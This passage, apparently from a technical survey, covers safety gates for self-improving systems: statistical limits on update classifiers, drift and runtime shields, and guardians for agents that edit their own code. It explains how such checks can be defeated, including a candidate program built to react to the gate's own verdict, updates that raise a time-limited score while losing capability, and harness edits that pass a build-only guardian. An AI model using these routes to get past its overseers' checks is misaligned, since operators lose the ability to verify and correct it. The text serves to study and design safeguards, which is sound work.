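The limit holds only while the amount of evidence is fixed. If the score is an average over test examples, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the separation between safe and unsafe updates, measured in standard deviations. To accept half of the safe updates at a risk of one in a million, the gate needs a separation of about 4.75 instead of 1, which takes about 23 times as much evidence. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Adding evidence works if safe and unsafe updates differ by a fixed amount. If many lie close to the boundary on either side, no practical amount of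 testing will separate them.

The overlap between safe and unsafe updates also depends on the information the gate receives. A safe update and an unsafe one may look identical in a short summary. But if safety means passing a fixed set of simulated routes, the full parameters determine whether an update is safe, so in principle there is no overlap, although computing the answer efficiently is hard. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not apply when safe and unsafe updates are perfectly separable.

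Scrivens's alternative relies on this. It starts with a controller that stays at least m away from every obstacle on the test routes. If changing the parameters by a distance d moves the controller's path by at most L × d, every controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original is also safe on those routes. The gate accepts any update inside this ball and refuses the rest. But the ball is itself an accept-or-reject rule based on the parameters, so the theorem doesn't show that checking proofs is possible where classifying updates is not. The ball works because m and L contain information that the overlapping scores lack.

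#### How much the ball allows

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compared the ball with 18 classifiers on a simulated controller with 240 parameters. All the classifiers failed the two requirements. One of them, retrained as labels accumulated, rejected every update after step 42 of 500. The others failed mostly because they kept making errors at a roughly steady rate. The criterion allows only a finite total of errors, which any steady rate eventually exceeds, even one error in a billion updates.

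The ball accepted all 500 of its updates with no errors, but those updates were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers. It accepted none at the larger size. The 500 small updates also can't have been cumulative, because a series of random steps of that size would have left the ball almost at once.

When the learner searched inside a ball for the best controller, its performance improved by 2.95%. To go further, the system has to measure a new margin and a new L around the improved controller, which requires extensive testing again. In a simulated arm, ten such rounds raised the reward by 4.31. The number of updates accepted with little testing is therefore a poor measure of progress.

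The guarantee is only as reliable as the value used for L. In the 240-parameter test, Scrivens estimated L from 300 trial changes and added a safety factor. For controllers of up to 17,408 parameters, the paper also gives bounds on L that it describes as provable, but at 17,408 parameters these bounds shrink the ball's radius to 0.00003, compared with 0.0238 using the estimated L.

For the language model GPT-2, Scrivens again had to estimate L. Here "safe" meant only that a change had not made the model more than twice as bad by a standard measure of predicting text. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, although 50 tests can't rule out an error rate of about 6%. Of the 100 changes tested outside the ball, 92 were also safe, and a gate using this ball would have refused all 92.

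### An update that depends on the verdict

Even with unlimited evidence and computing time, a gate that must reach a decision on every pair of programs will sometimes accept an update that is not an improvement or reject one that is. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, using a very simple standard. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. An update is an improvement if it raises the score from 0 to 1.

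Take a current program that scores 0, and a candidate that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the current program and on itself.
2. If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate refuses the candidate, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and brings no improvement. If the gate refuses it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code in this way. The candidate always finishes because the gate does.

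A gate can still avoid wrongly accepting changes by requiring a proof that each one is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. But Moser and colleagues show that any such gate must miss infinitely many real improvements.

Some obvious changes to the gate don't get around the theorem. If the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, the list can contain a candidate that reacts to the gate's choice. If the gate makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time, a slower program can work through every possible sequence of choices and take the majority answer. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

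#### Restrictions that remove the obstacle

The proof needs programs that can run for an unlimited time. If the gate instead considers a fixed number of proposals, limits the time for generating each one, and scores each program by what it does within a fixed number of steps, it can run them all and choose correctly by that score. The trick then fails because a candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed the step limit and score 0.

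Restricting the kind of update can also remove the obstacle. The spam filter's updates change only a list of weights, and the filter always finishes its sum, so no update can make it run the gate. The same is true of an ordinary image classifier. For these systems, the shortage of test examples is a much more serious limit than the theorem. An agent that may rewrite its own code is closer to the unrestricted case, although in practice it too runs under time limits.

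Moser and colleagues also discuss generating proposals without access to the gate or its past decisions, which prevents the learner from deliberately building an update around the gate's verdict. This does not restore the full guarantee, because a generator that listed every possible program would eventually include the troublesome one. The theorem covers only fully automatic gates, so it does not apply when a person makes some of the decisions.

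With a time limit, the gate's guarantees cover only what happens within that limit. Moser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of updates that can be constructed for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to score within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate would have approved every update. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

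## Changing conditions, and the danger of standing still

A frozen spam filter gets worse as spam changes. A gate that only slows the filter's learning can cause a milder form of the same problem, and the delay does more harm when spam changes faster.

### How far a slowed learner falls behind

Suppose a system has one parameter, the power setting of a pump, and the best setting rises by v at every step as the pump wears. Left alone, the learner would close a fraction g of the gap between the current and the best setting at each step. A gate reduces that fraction to αg, where α is the attenuation factor. Then the best setting moves again:

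new gap = (1 − αg) × old gap + v

The gap settles when each update closes exactly v:

gap = v/(αg)

With v = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the gap just before each update is 0.2 at α = 1 and 1.0 at α = 0.2. The slowed learner is five times as far behind, but it still moves as fast as its target. A gate that vetoes four updates in five at random produces the same average gap, with more fluctuation.

A cap on the size of each step can be much worse. If the gate allows at most 0.05 per step, the gap between the learner and the target grows by 0.05 per step, or 50 over 1,000 steps. A cap above v prevents this continual growth but slows recovery from sudden changes. If the target jumps by 10 and then stays still, a learner without a cap gets within 0.1 of it in seven steps, while one capped at 0.05 per step needs about 200.

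Limits on total movement have the same weakness. Yoon and colleagues' budget allows the equivalent of ρ full updates per step, so if no full update is longer than ℓ, the learner will fall behind when the best parameters move faster than ρℓ per step. Scrivens's method keeps the parameters inside a ball around their original values, so it cannot follow a steady drift for long either. If the best parameters start at the centre of a ball of radius 5 and move 0.1 per step in one direction, they leave it after 50 steps.

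### Less noise, more lag

Slowing the learner also has a benefit, because the learner never sees the best setting exactly. Suppose each observation of it contains random noise with variance σ². Write k for αg. Each update keeps a share 1 − k of the old random error and adds a share k of the new noise, so the variance V of the setting satisfies

V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ²

which gives V = σ² × k/(2 − k). At k = 0.5, a third of the noise variance gets into the setting. At k = 0.1, only about a twentieth does.

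The average squared error is the square of the lag plus this variance. With g = 0.5 and σ² = 1, it depends on the speed of drift as follows:

| Movement of the target per step | Error at α = 1 | Error at α = 0.2 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 | As close to 0 as possible |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.61 |

An attenuation factor of 0.2 is close to ideal for the slow target but nearly three times as bad as no gate for the fast one. An engineer who tuned the gate while the target was moving slowly would have no warning of this. Norm clipping cuts updates most when the learner has fallen behind and needs large ones, because larger errors produce larger updates.

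The theory of online learning gives the same trade-off for systems with many parameters. Suppose the loss is convex but changes at every step, the parameters stay in a region of diameter D, no gradient is longer than G, and the best parameters move by v per step on average. A gradient step brings the learner closer to the current optimum unless its loss is already nearly as low, and the movement of the optimum undoes part of that progress. Adding up the gains and losses over a long run gives

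average excess loss ≤ Dv/(αη) + αηG²/2

Zinkevich derived a bound of this form in 2003. The first term on the right side is the loss due to lag, and the second is the loss due to steps that are too long. With D = G = 1, v = 0.0002 and a learning rate η of 0.02, each term is 0.01. A gate that quarters every update raises the first term to 0.04 and lowers the second to 0.0025, so the bound roughly doubles. This is a worst-case limit for plain gradient steps, and neural networks don't meet its conditions, but it shows why no single value of α suits every speed of drift.

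Testing takes time, so an approved update may rest on old measurements. If the pump's learner corrects a fraction k = 0.5 of a gap measured five steps earlier, and ignores the corrections it has made since, it overshoots by more each time. The swings die away only if k is below about 0.28. A gate that halves every update therefore makes the system stable, with a lag of 0.4. Learning faster requires faster testing as well as large steps. Tran requires a margin for delay, alongside margins for measurement error and step size, before the controller may release an update.

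### When the gate itself is out of date

A gate can also fall behind because its test data are old. Suppose it tests spam filters on mail collected in January, and a new kind of message has since grown to 30% of the mail:

| | January's kinds of mail | New kind | Current mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90% correct | 80% | 87.0% |
| Candidate | 89% correct | 88% | 88.7% |

The candidate is better for users now, but it fails the January test. It would outperform the incumbent on any test in which more than a ninth of the messages were of the new kind. The incumbent does better on the old data because it learned to handle that mail, and perhaps also because it was selected using the same test.

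When the test data are updated, the gate has to score both the candidate and the incumbent on the same current examples. If it compares the candidate's new score with the incumbent's old one, a candidate that scores 88.7% on current mail looks worse than an incumbent that scored 90% in January, even though the incumbent might score lower on current mail.

Snapshots go out of date in a similar way. If the pump's supervisor restores a snapshot from 100 steps earlier, it adds 10 to a gap that was 0.2. This is worth doing if a faulty update moved the setting by 30, but not if the update moved it by only 3. The original version is the oldest snapshot, and it can be unreliable in the new conditions, as with the image classifiers that adapt to altered photographs.

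### Alarms, rolling tests and expiry dates

One remedy is an alarm that signals drift when errors rise. The method that Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004 tracks the running error rate p and its standard error s, and records both values at the point where p + s is lowest. It signals drift when the current p + s exceeds the recorded p by three times the recorded s.

Suppose a filter has made errors on 10% of 1,000 emails when its error rate doubles to 20%. Ignoring chance variation, the alarm comes after about 240 more emails. If the filter had run for 10,000 emails first, the alarm would take about 640 more, because the long record of good performance dilutes the recent errors. The alarm also needs correct labels, which may arrive weeks late or never.

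Either a bad update or drift can raise errors enough to set off an alarm. A supervisor can tell which by running an old version of the system on the same inputs, without acting on its answers. If the old version has also got worse, conditions have probably changed, and rolling back to it won't help.

Some monitors adjust their safety margins as conditions change. In adaptive conformal inference, the monitor predicts how far the system may stray and widens its margin after each outcome that falls outside it. The usual version reacts equally to slight and severe breaches, so the margin can widen too slowly when a system is diverging quickly. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes the correction proportional to the severity of the breach. The method guarantees limits on how often breaches occur over the long run and how severe they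 are on average.

A long-run limit on the failure rate may be too weak for an operator with a single system, because a 5% limit over 1,000 rounds still permits 50 failures in a row. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a language model that one organisation keeps training on its own data. They argue that its operator needs a certificate that holds on that deployment's data at every round, without pooling results from other deployments or waiting for a long-run average.

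With rolling test data, the gate replaces old examples as new ones arrive, or gives the old ones less weight. If each example counts 1% less than the next newer one, the weighted test has the precision of about 199 equally weighted examples, with an average age of 99 examples. With a 0.1% reduction, it has the precision of about 1,999, with an average age of 999. As with the learner, a shorter memory makes the test noisier, while a longer one makes it slower to reflect changing conditions.

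Attri's *CERT-FLOW* applies age weighting to a scout robot that plans routes over changing ground, where rain may turn a track to mud. In every round, the planner computes upper and lower limits on the cost of the best route and corrects them for stale measurements, so the limits widen as data age instead of staying narrow and becoming wrong. The robot can also take new measurements, choosing those that will narrow the limits fastest. A gate on updates could likewise request human labels for the recent examples that would most help determine whether to allow an update.

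An expiry date works even when no new labels arrive, but it requires a limit on how fast conditions can change. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) shows how to convert a safety margin into a time. Let h be the current margin, h_min the smallest acceptable one, and r(h) the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. An approval then stays valid for at least

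∫ ds/r(s), taken from h_min to h

If a robot is 3 metres from a wall, must stay at least 1 metre away and can approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the approval lasts 4 seconds. When several conditions must hold together, the approval lasts only until the earliest time that any of them could fail.

The same arithmetic could set an expiry date for a snapshot. If drift lowered a spam filter's accuracy by at most half a percentage point a month, a snapshot that is 92% accurate would meet a required minimum of 88% for eight months. Nobody can guarantee that limit for spam, because a new campaign can make a filter inaccurate overnight. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to machines that wear at a rate engineers have measured. An expired snapshot should be retested on current data rather than deleted, because old conditions sometimes return.

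#### A shield with old assumptions

A check that relies on a model of the machine can also be out of date, even if it never uses test data. Suppose a shield takes over a car's brakes at the last moment its calculations allow. At 20 metres per second, a 1,000 kg car with a braking force of 8,000 newtons stops in 25 metres. If a load raises its mass to 1,500 kg and wear reduces the braking force to 6,000 newtons, it needs 50 metres. If the shield still starts braking only 25 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at about 14 metres per second.

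*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports this failure in experiments that varied braking force and mass. With an outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated collisions at every setting tested. The corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When they were strong, it left the controller more freedom, and the controller reached its goal more often. Fine-tuning or retraining the controller as well helped in some settings and made little difference in others, but updating the shield mattered more for safety in these experiments.

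### When keeping the old controller is unsafe

An outdated spam filter usually does its damage slowly, but a controller for a physical system can become dangerous within seconds if conditions change and it doesn't adapt. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* lists reasons for using adaptive controllers, including damage to the aircraft, extreme failures and unexpected orientations, such as flying upside down.

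Suppose a controller corrects half of its measured error at every step, so the error halves each time. If a fault then reverses the actuator, each correction increases the error by half, and after ten steps the error is about 58 times as large. A gate that vetoes the learner's update after the fault leaves in place a controller that is certain to fail.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) tested such faults on a simulated spacecraft. Two controllers that took no account of faults, one conventional and one trained by reinforcement learning, recovered from none of them. A controller that inferred the fault while running recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators. It also recovered from 94.4% of faults in which actuators pushed too hard or too weakly, compared with 55% for the best conventional adaptive controller. A retrained version recovered from only 57% to 67% of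 faults outside the range covered in training, and four times as much training data from inside that range made it worse. Adapting worked better than not adapting, but it was not reliable enough to run unsupervised.

### Screening changes of controller

Ng and Kim's gate tries to allow such adaptation without letting it destabilise the machine. Their example of two controllers that are safe alone and dangerous together comes down to two small matrices. The machine's state at each step is the previous state multiplied by a matrix, plus any new disturbance, and the choice of controller determines the matrix:

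| Controller | First number becomes | Second number becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × first | 10 × first + 0.9 × second |
| B | 0.9 × first + 10 × second | 0.9 × second |

If the state starts at (1, 0) and A is applied at every step, the second number climbs to about 39 after ten steps, then falls to about 0.03 after 100. B does the same with the two numbers swapped. But A followed by B turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 10) and then into (100.81, 9), because B is applied while the state is still growing under A and magnifies it again.

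Both controllers pass a check of their long-run behaviour, which the eigenvalues of each controller's matrix determine. Both would fail if the state had to shrink at every step, although either is acceptable alone. Ng and Kim require the state to shrink over any run of N steps. They multiply the matrices for those steps together and require the product's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any state, to be at most 1 − ε.

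When the learner proposes a controller, the gate runs this check N times:

1. the candidate for one step, after the last N − 1 steps actually taken;
2. the candidate for two steps, after the last N − 2;
3. and so on, up to the candidate for all N steps.

If every product passes, the system switches to the candidate. The checks confirm that the candidate can stay in use for as long as necessary, so the gate can also safely refuse later candidates. With the experiment's settings of N = 150 and ε = 0.1, any disturbance shrinks by at least a tenth every 150 steps, and new disturbances of limited size can't build up indefinitely.

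The proof covers any learning algorithm, however badly it behaves, but it shows only that the state stays within some limit, which can be too large to be useful in practice. In the two-controller example, the formula gives a limit more than 10¹⁵⁰ times the largest disturbance, although the states in the experiment stayed small. Ng and Kim also show that, provided N is large enough, the gate will accept every proposal from a learner that switches slowly enough among a finite set of stable controllers. This result does not cover a learner that has to switch quickly.

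#### A bug in a simulated airliner

Ng and Kim's larger test used a standard model of a Boeing 747 in cruise. The controller moved the rudder and ailerons, and received noisy readings of two of the four quantities describing the aircraft's motion. From time to time the more reliable sensor became the less reliable one, so the learner kept estimating how noisy each sensor was and redesigned the controller accordingly.

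Because of a subtle bug, an update to the learner's variance estimate could overshoot zero and give a negative value, which is impossible for a variance. The design software then returned a controller that ignored both sensors, and did so again at every later step. The simulated aircraft went into growing oscillations without the gate, but stayed stable when the gate rejected the faulty controllers.

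The refusal also ended the adaptation, because every later proposal was faulty. The aircraft kept the last controller that had passed, with an estimate of sensor noise that would be wrong the next time the sensors changed places. This was far better than a crash, and it was safe because the aircraft itself had not changed.

If a wing is damaged, the matrices in the check no longer describe the aircraft, so the check guarantees nothing whether it accepts or refuses a proposal. Ng and Kim suggest checking each proposal against every aircraft in a set of possible ones. If the dynamics can vary between two extremes at each step, a run of 20 steps has about a million combinations, and a run of 150 has far too many to check. They say that changing how the state is represented often makes it sufficient to check very short runs. In helicopter simulations, an approximate version of the gate stabilised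 a learner that otherwise caused oscillations.

### Giving a controller time to recover

Many designs keep a trusted backup controller and switch to it when the learner's controller gets into trouble, but timing the switch is difficult. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a common policy, switching when a short-range prediction shows a violation, can act after inertia has already made the violation unavoidable. It is safe to switch as soon as the system leaves the region that the backup is proven to handle, but this can rule out safe uses of the learner's controller.

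The designer must also decide when to switch back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes an unlatched system, which returns control as soon as the warning condition ends, from a latched one, which waits for a separate release condition. An aircraft's automatic ground-avoidance system is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other latched systems wait for a human operator or a reset.

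A latched shield that trips at the first breach can prevent an adaptive controller from recovering after a fault. The controller needs a short time to work out what has changed, and the spacecraft's error grows in the meantime. If the shield puts the spacecraft into a holding mode at the first excessive reading, the controller never finishes adapting, and a failure is recorded even if the controller was about to recover. Shojaei found that such a shield could suppress even a capable controller.

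#### Setting the deadline

Shojaei's alternative gives the controller a deadline for recovery and sets it by *split conformal prediction*, which uses recorded runs to make a prediction with a known error rate. The general method works as follows for recovery times:

1. Take n test runs in which the controller recovered from a fault, and list the recovery times from shortest to longest.
2. Choose the permitted share δ of recoveries that may miss the deadline.
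3. Set the deadline at position (n + 1)(1 − δ) in the list, rounded up.

With 99 runs and δ = 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest recorded recovery time. If the next recovery is like the recorded ones, its time is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it meets the deadline with a probability of at least 95%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Fewer than 19 runs are too few to set a 95% deadline this way.

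The list has to leave out faults from which the controller never recovers. Shojaei's controller failed to recover from 5.6% of the faults that changed an actuator's strength, so a deadline meant to cover 95% of those faults would never arrive. The guarantee therefore limits needless takeovers only for faults from which the controller would have recovered. Once the deadline passes, the shield can assume the controller won't recover.

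The shield also considers the controller's adaptation when deciding whether to engage. In Shojaei's simulated tests, this combination kept the controller 94.5% autonomous while still catching cases in which the controller did not recover. The deadline's reliability depends on how closely the next fault matches the recorded ones, and faults outside the training range may take longer to overcome. An update to the controller can also change its recovery times, so the gate would have to measure them again before relying on the old deadline.

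#### How long the machine can wait

Waiting is not necessarily safe just because there is a recovery deadline. A spacecraft pointing slightly the wrong way may have minutes to spare, while a car drifting out of its lane has very little time. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a supervisor leaves the new controller untouched until shortly before the last moment when a verified recovery controller could still bring the robot back. This requires an accurate model of the recovery controller's behaviour, but not of the learner's.

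A designer needs to know how long recoveries usually take and how late the backup can still rescue the machine. If 95% of recoveries take less than 40 seconds and the backup can still rescue the machine after 60, the supervisor can wait 40 seconds. If the backup's last chance comes at 25 seconds, the supervisor has to take over by then, even though this will interrupt some recoveries that would have succeeded. The backup's own response also takes time. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting the machine's course. The paper proposes a method that guarantees timely recovery.

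The supervisor should also check that a recovery lasts. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) started three simulated controllers outside their safe region. An adaptive controller that allowed for uncertainty returned in 0.528 seconds, within its proven limit of 2.324 seconds, and stayed inside. A controller that did not allow for uncertainty returned in 0.707 seconds but then left again and never settled. An unlatched shield that checked only for the first return would have counted both as successes.

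Like Qin and colleagues, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring task success as well as safety. It also recommends measuring false alarms, delay and recovery success.

### A teacher that takes over

The backup in the older designs is a fixed controller, so it has the same weakness as an old snapshot. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backup that adapts to current conditions and also corrects what the learner learns. The paper calls the learner the student and the backup the teacher.

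Engineers define a safe set of states, such as a range of speeds and heights for a walking robot, and a smaller region inside it called the envelope. The student controls the robot and learns while the state is inside the envelope. When the state crosses its edge, the following happens:

1. The teacher takes the robot's present state and updates a simple physical model of its motion.
2. It picks a temporary goal between that state and the robot's final goal, inside the envelope.
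3. It computes a controller that moves the robot steadily towards the temporary goal, stays in the safe set and respects the limits of the motors. This takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds.
4. It controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, then returns control to the student.

A temporary goal outside the envelope could trap the robot there, with the teacher permanently in control. A takeover that is too short could do the same, because it would end with the robot still outside the envelope.

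While the teacher acts, the system also changes the student's stored experience. The student's command adds a learned part to a fixed part from a physical model. If the teacher orders a force of 10 where the fixed part would give 3, the system records 7 as the learned part, along with the action's reward. The student later trains on this corrected record, so its learning continues during the takeover, with better examples than it would have produced itself. This gives the supervisor far more than attenuation-only authority, since it drives the robot and writes part of the student's training data.

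#### Tests on a cart and a walking robot

In a simulation, the student had to balance a pole on a moving cart despite random disturbances and friction outside the range of its earlier training. *Runtime Learning Machine* compares the full system with two other learners, each tested alone and with a conventional fixed backup. In the episodes shown, only the full system always stayed in the safe set. The failures with a fixed backup support the concern about old models, although the full system differed from those designs in both its updated model and its corrected experience.

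The researchers then tested the student from ten random starting positions with the teacher switched off. After five training episodes, the student kept the cart and pole in the safe set. After 20, it kept them within the smaller envelope and came closer to the goal, and by then the teacher seldom had to act during training.

They also tested a four-legged robot that had trained in simulation at 0.6 metres per second and now had to walk at 0.35. A version that kept learning without a teacher broke the safety limits on speed and height. With the teacher, the robot stayed within those limits in the episodes examined, and the student learned to walk safely within 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. The robot also withstood combinations of kicks, pushes, interrupted computing and a load of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. The evidence is mainly plotted runs and videos, with no failure rate over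 many trials.

The claim of safety throughout the system's life assumes that the gap between the teacher's model and the real robot changes only gradually as the state changes, and that the sensors, motors and computer work correctly. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reversed motor, the fault that Shojaei's controller learned to overcome. The teacher also reacts only after the state has left the envelope, so the envelope needs enough room around it. Cao and colleagues leave earlier warning to future work. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes a design that hands over control only when the state leaves the safe set itself, so engineers who use it have to draw that set well inside the real physical limits.

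Updating the backup while the machine runs takes computing time, which small onboard computers may not have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does the slow analysis of each controller in advance, then uses current conditions to work out quickly where that controller is safe. In its tests, the vehicle stayed within 1 metre of its path, and the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The method worked in simulation, but on the physical vehicle the researchers had to add safety margins for motion their model left out.

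## Systems that edit their own code and instructions

A language-model agent can learn without changing the model's weights. The software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the text the model receives, gives it tools, stores its memories and carries out its actions. Some agents now rewrite this software as they work, so an update is an edit to a prompt, a tool, a saved procedure (a "skill") or program code. Some neural networks also add new parts to their own structure.

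### Why an edit has no natural size

A gate that limits the number of changed characters can pass a dangerous edit and block a harmless one. If a mail agent's instructions include the line "Never delete a message without asking the user," removing the first word reverses the rule. Renaming every variable in the agent's code may alter thousands of lines without changing its behaviour.

Scaling updates down doesn't carry over to code edits either. STABLE can merge a tenth of an adapter into a model, but a tenth of a code edit will usually fail to run. A gate can instead limit how often the system uses the edited version, for instance to 5% of tasks. This reduces the total harm from a bad edit, but not the harm it does on each of those tasks.

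Sengupta's agent has a harness and a short list of numerical settings. To measure the distance between two versions of the agent, he takes the ordinary distance between their settings and adds 1 if the harness has changed at all. Correcting a spelling mistake in the harness therefore adds as much as rewriting it completely, so he estimates the effect of harness edits from the agent's rewards.

An edit can also change how the agent makes later edits. An agent that breaks its own file-editing tool may be unable to repair it, whereas a bad update to a spam filter's weights leaves the rule for computing the next update intact. An agent can rewrite its instructions on when to attempt improvements, which affects every later proposal.

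### Exo: an editable agent with a protected core

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent a faulty edit from disabling both the agent and the logic that would repair it, or from erasing the record of what went wrong.

Exo divides the agent into two parts. The *executor*, which the agent may edit, contains the prompts, the tools, the rules for choosing what the model sees, and the strategy for improving all of these. The protected core contains the history, stored files and passwords, and controls the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. It also includes the *guardian*, a separate program that decides whether a new executor goes into use. The starting executor has about 1,000 lines of code and the core about 20,000.

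An edit proceeds as follows:

1. The agent finds a problem in its history, which records messages, tool results and costs.
2. It edits a copy of the executor's source code in the sandbox, using its ordinary tools.
3. It asks the guardian to replace the running executor.
4. The guardian builds the candidate, meaning that it turns the source code into a runnable program, and applies its check.
5. If the candidate passes, it continues the unfinished task with the same history and sandbox. Otherwise the old executor stays.

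The core records the request and the outcome. Nobody can overwrite this history through Exo's normal operations, and the core keeps earlier versions of memories and files when they change. The operator can therefore restore the code, the stored data and the sandbox separately. If a new tool damages files in the sandbox, for example, the operator can restore the files and the old executor but keep a useful memory saved since then. The history survives a rollback, so the restored agent can see what it tried and how it failed.

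By default, the guardian checks only that the build succeeds, so the mail agent that lost the word "Never" would pass. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't guarantee that a new version works correctly or is an improvement, and they suggest stronger ones, such as trial runs in a copy of the environment. A candidate may also build and then hang, so an independent program needs the authority to stop it and start a fallback. Restoring the sandbox may not recover everything, because one common type of snapshot omits the memory of running programs.

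The experiments show that self-editing can save money. In a multiplayer game, Exo made 16 edits to itself while training its combat skills, including a tool that carries out many attacks without calling the model each time. After ten minutes it had spent $0.31, while two other agents had spent $0.12 and $0.16, but by the end it had spent $3.71 and they had spent $7.26 and $7.95. These figures come from one run per agent. On quests, which offer little repetition, Exo was the most expensive of the three.

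A fairer comparison, on a benchmark of everyday app requests called AppWorld, pitted the self-editing agent against an otherwise identical one that could not edit its harness. Self-editing cut the cost per held-out task from $0.359 to $0.141, and both agents passed 96.9% of the tasks. With a weaker language model, the two agents had similar costs and pass rates. All of these experiments measure cost and task success, so they don't show how well a guardian would catch harmful edits.

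### Testing a network that grows

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a stricter gate for a neural network that adds units, layers and inputs to itself. The system allows only structural edits that initially leave the network's output unchanged. A new unit, for example, starts with an outgoing weight of 0. The network multiplies the unit's output by this weight, so the unit has no effect until training changes the weight.

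This removes the immediate danger of a structural edit, but the training that follows can still do harm, so the system trains a working copy. The copy replaces the version in service only if it scores strictly higher on the most recent examples in a labelled stream that the system never trains on. Unlike Exo's default guardian, which would accept a candidate that runs but performs worse, this gate would reject it if the test revealed the decline.

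Xie found that, in the settings he measured, there was no way to observe the value of new capacity before adopting it. His system therefore adds capacity first and tests it afterwards. On three of four tasks, it did as well as or better than a standard method that penalises changes to important weights, but the standard method adapted better on the fourth.

The served model "can only improve or stay" in its measured score at the time of adoption, provided the gate scores both versions on the same examples, but its true performance could still fall. If a gate requires only a higher score, with no margin for chance, nearly half of the candidates that are exactly as good as the current model may pass. Xie also limits the safety claim to careless operators, not malicious ones.

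### Limiting what the system can become

A network that keeps growing can eventually fit almost any set of test answers. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) therefore combines a test of improvement with a limit on *capacity*, the variety of rules that the system could learn. For yes-or-no decisions, it measures capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that these rules can match however the examples are labelled.

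The gate accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

- candidate's error ≤ incumbent's error − (2ε + τ), with both errors measured on the same n validation examples;
- the candidate belongs to a family, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data, whose capacity is at most K.

Here τ is the required improvement, and ε limits how far the measured error of any rule in the family can be from its true error. The margin includes 2ε because the test may flatter the candidate and also be too harsh on the incumbent. Apart from a constant factor,

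ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where δ is the probability that the limit fails. Leaving out that constant, 10,000 examples and δ = 5% give:

| Capacity limit K | ε | Measured improvement needed, besides τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 7 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.101 | 20 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | Impossible |

If the limit on ε holds, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, which caps the number of accepted edits. For example, if the error starts at 20%, the best rule in the family has an error of 8%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most six edits.

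The guarantee covers the whole family at once, so it holds no matter how the learner found a candidate or how many others it tried. The gate can reuse the same validation examples even when the learner responds to each verdict, as long as the family and thresholds stay fixed.

This protection disappears without a capacity limit. A family with enough capacity can contain a rule that answers every validation example correctly but does no better than guessing on other examples. ε grows with K, and if K has no limit, no fixed number of examples is enough. Wang and colleagues prove that a system is guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, if and only if the capacity of everything it can reach is bounded.

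The limit on capacity has to cover all the versions the system can reach together, not just each one separately. Otherwise, each version could contain a single fixed rule, and so have a capacity of 0, even though the full collection contained every possible rule.

Limiting the length of programs that make yes-or-no decisions would also limit their capacity. There are only finitely many programs of b bits or fewer, and their VC dimension is at most b. But a 1,000-line program with 40 bytes per line has 320,000 bits. Reducing ε to 0.05 for all programs of that length would take about 128 million validation examples, and any saved data the program could consult would add to the total. A length cap is therefore much more practical for a small classifier than for an agent's harness.

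These are worst-case results, and large neural networks often perform far better on new data than such bounds predict. Wang and colleagues also assume that all examples come independently from an unchanging source. A gate that tests each finished candidate on fresh examples, as in Statistical Gödel Machines, can avoid the capacity limit when deciding whether that candidate is better, but it does not guarantee that the learner will find a good candidate.

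### Measuring the change in behaviour

The gate that Cai and colleagues propose measures how much an edit affects tasks that the agent used to complete, without comparing the code. It estimates the change in average reward on each task, then averages the absolute values. If the average rewards on four equally common tasks change by +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, this measure gives 0.05, even though the total reward hasn't changed.

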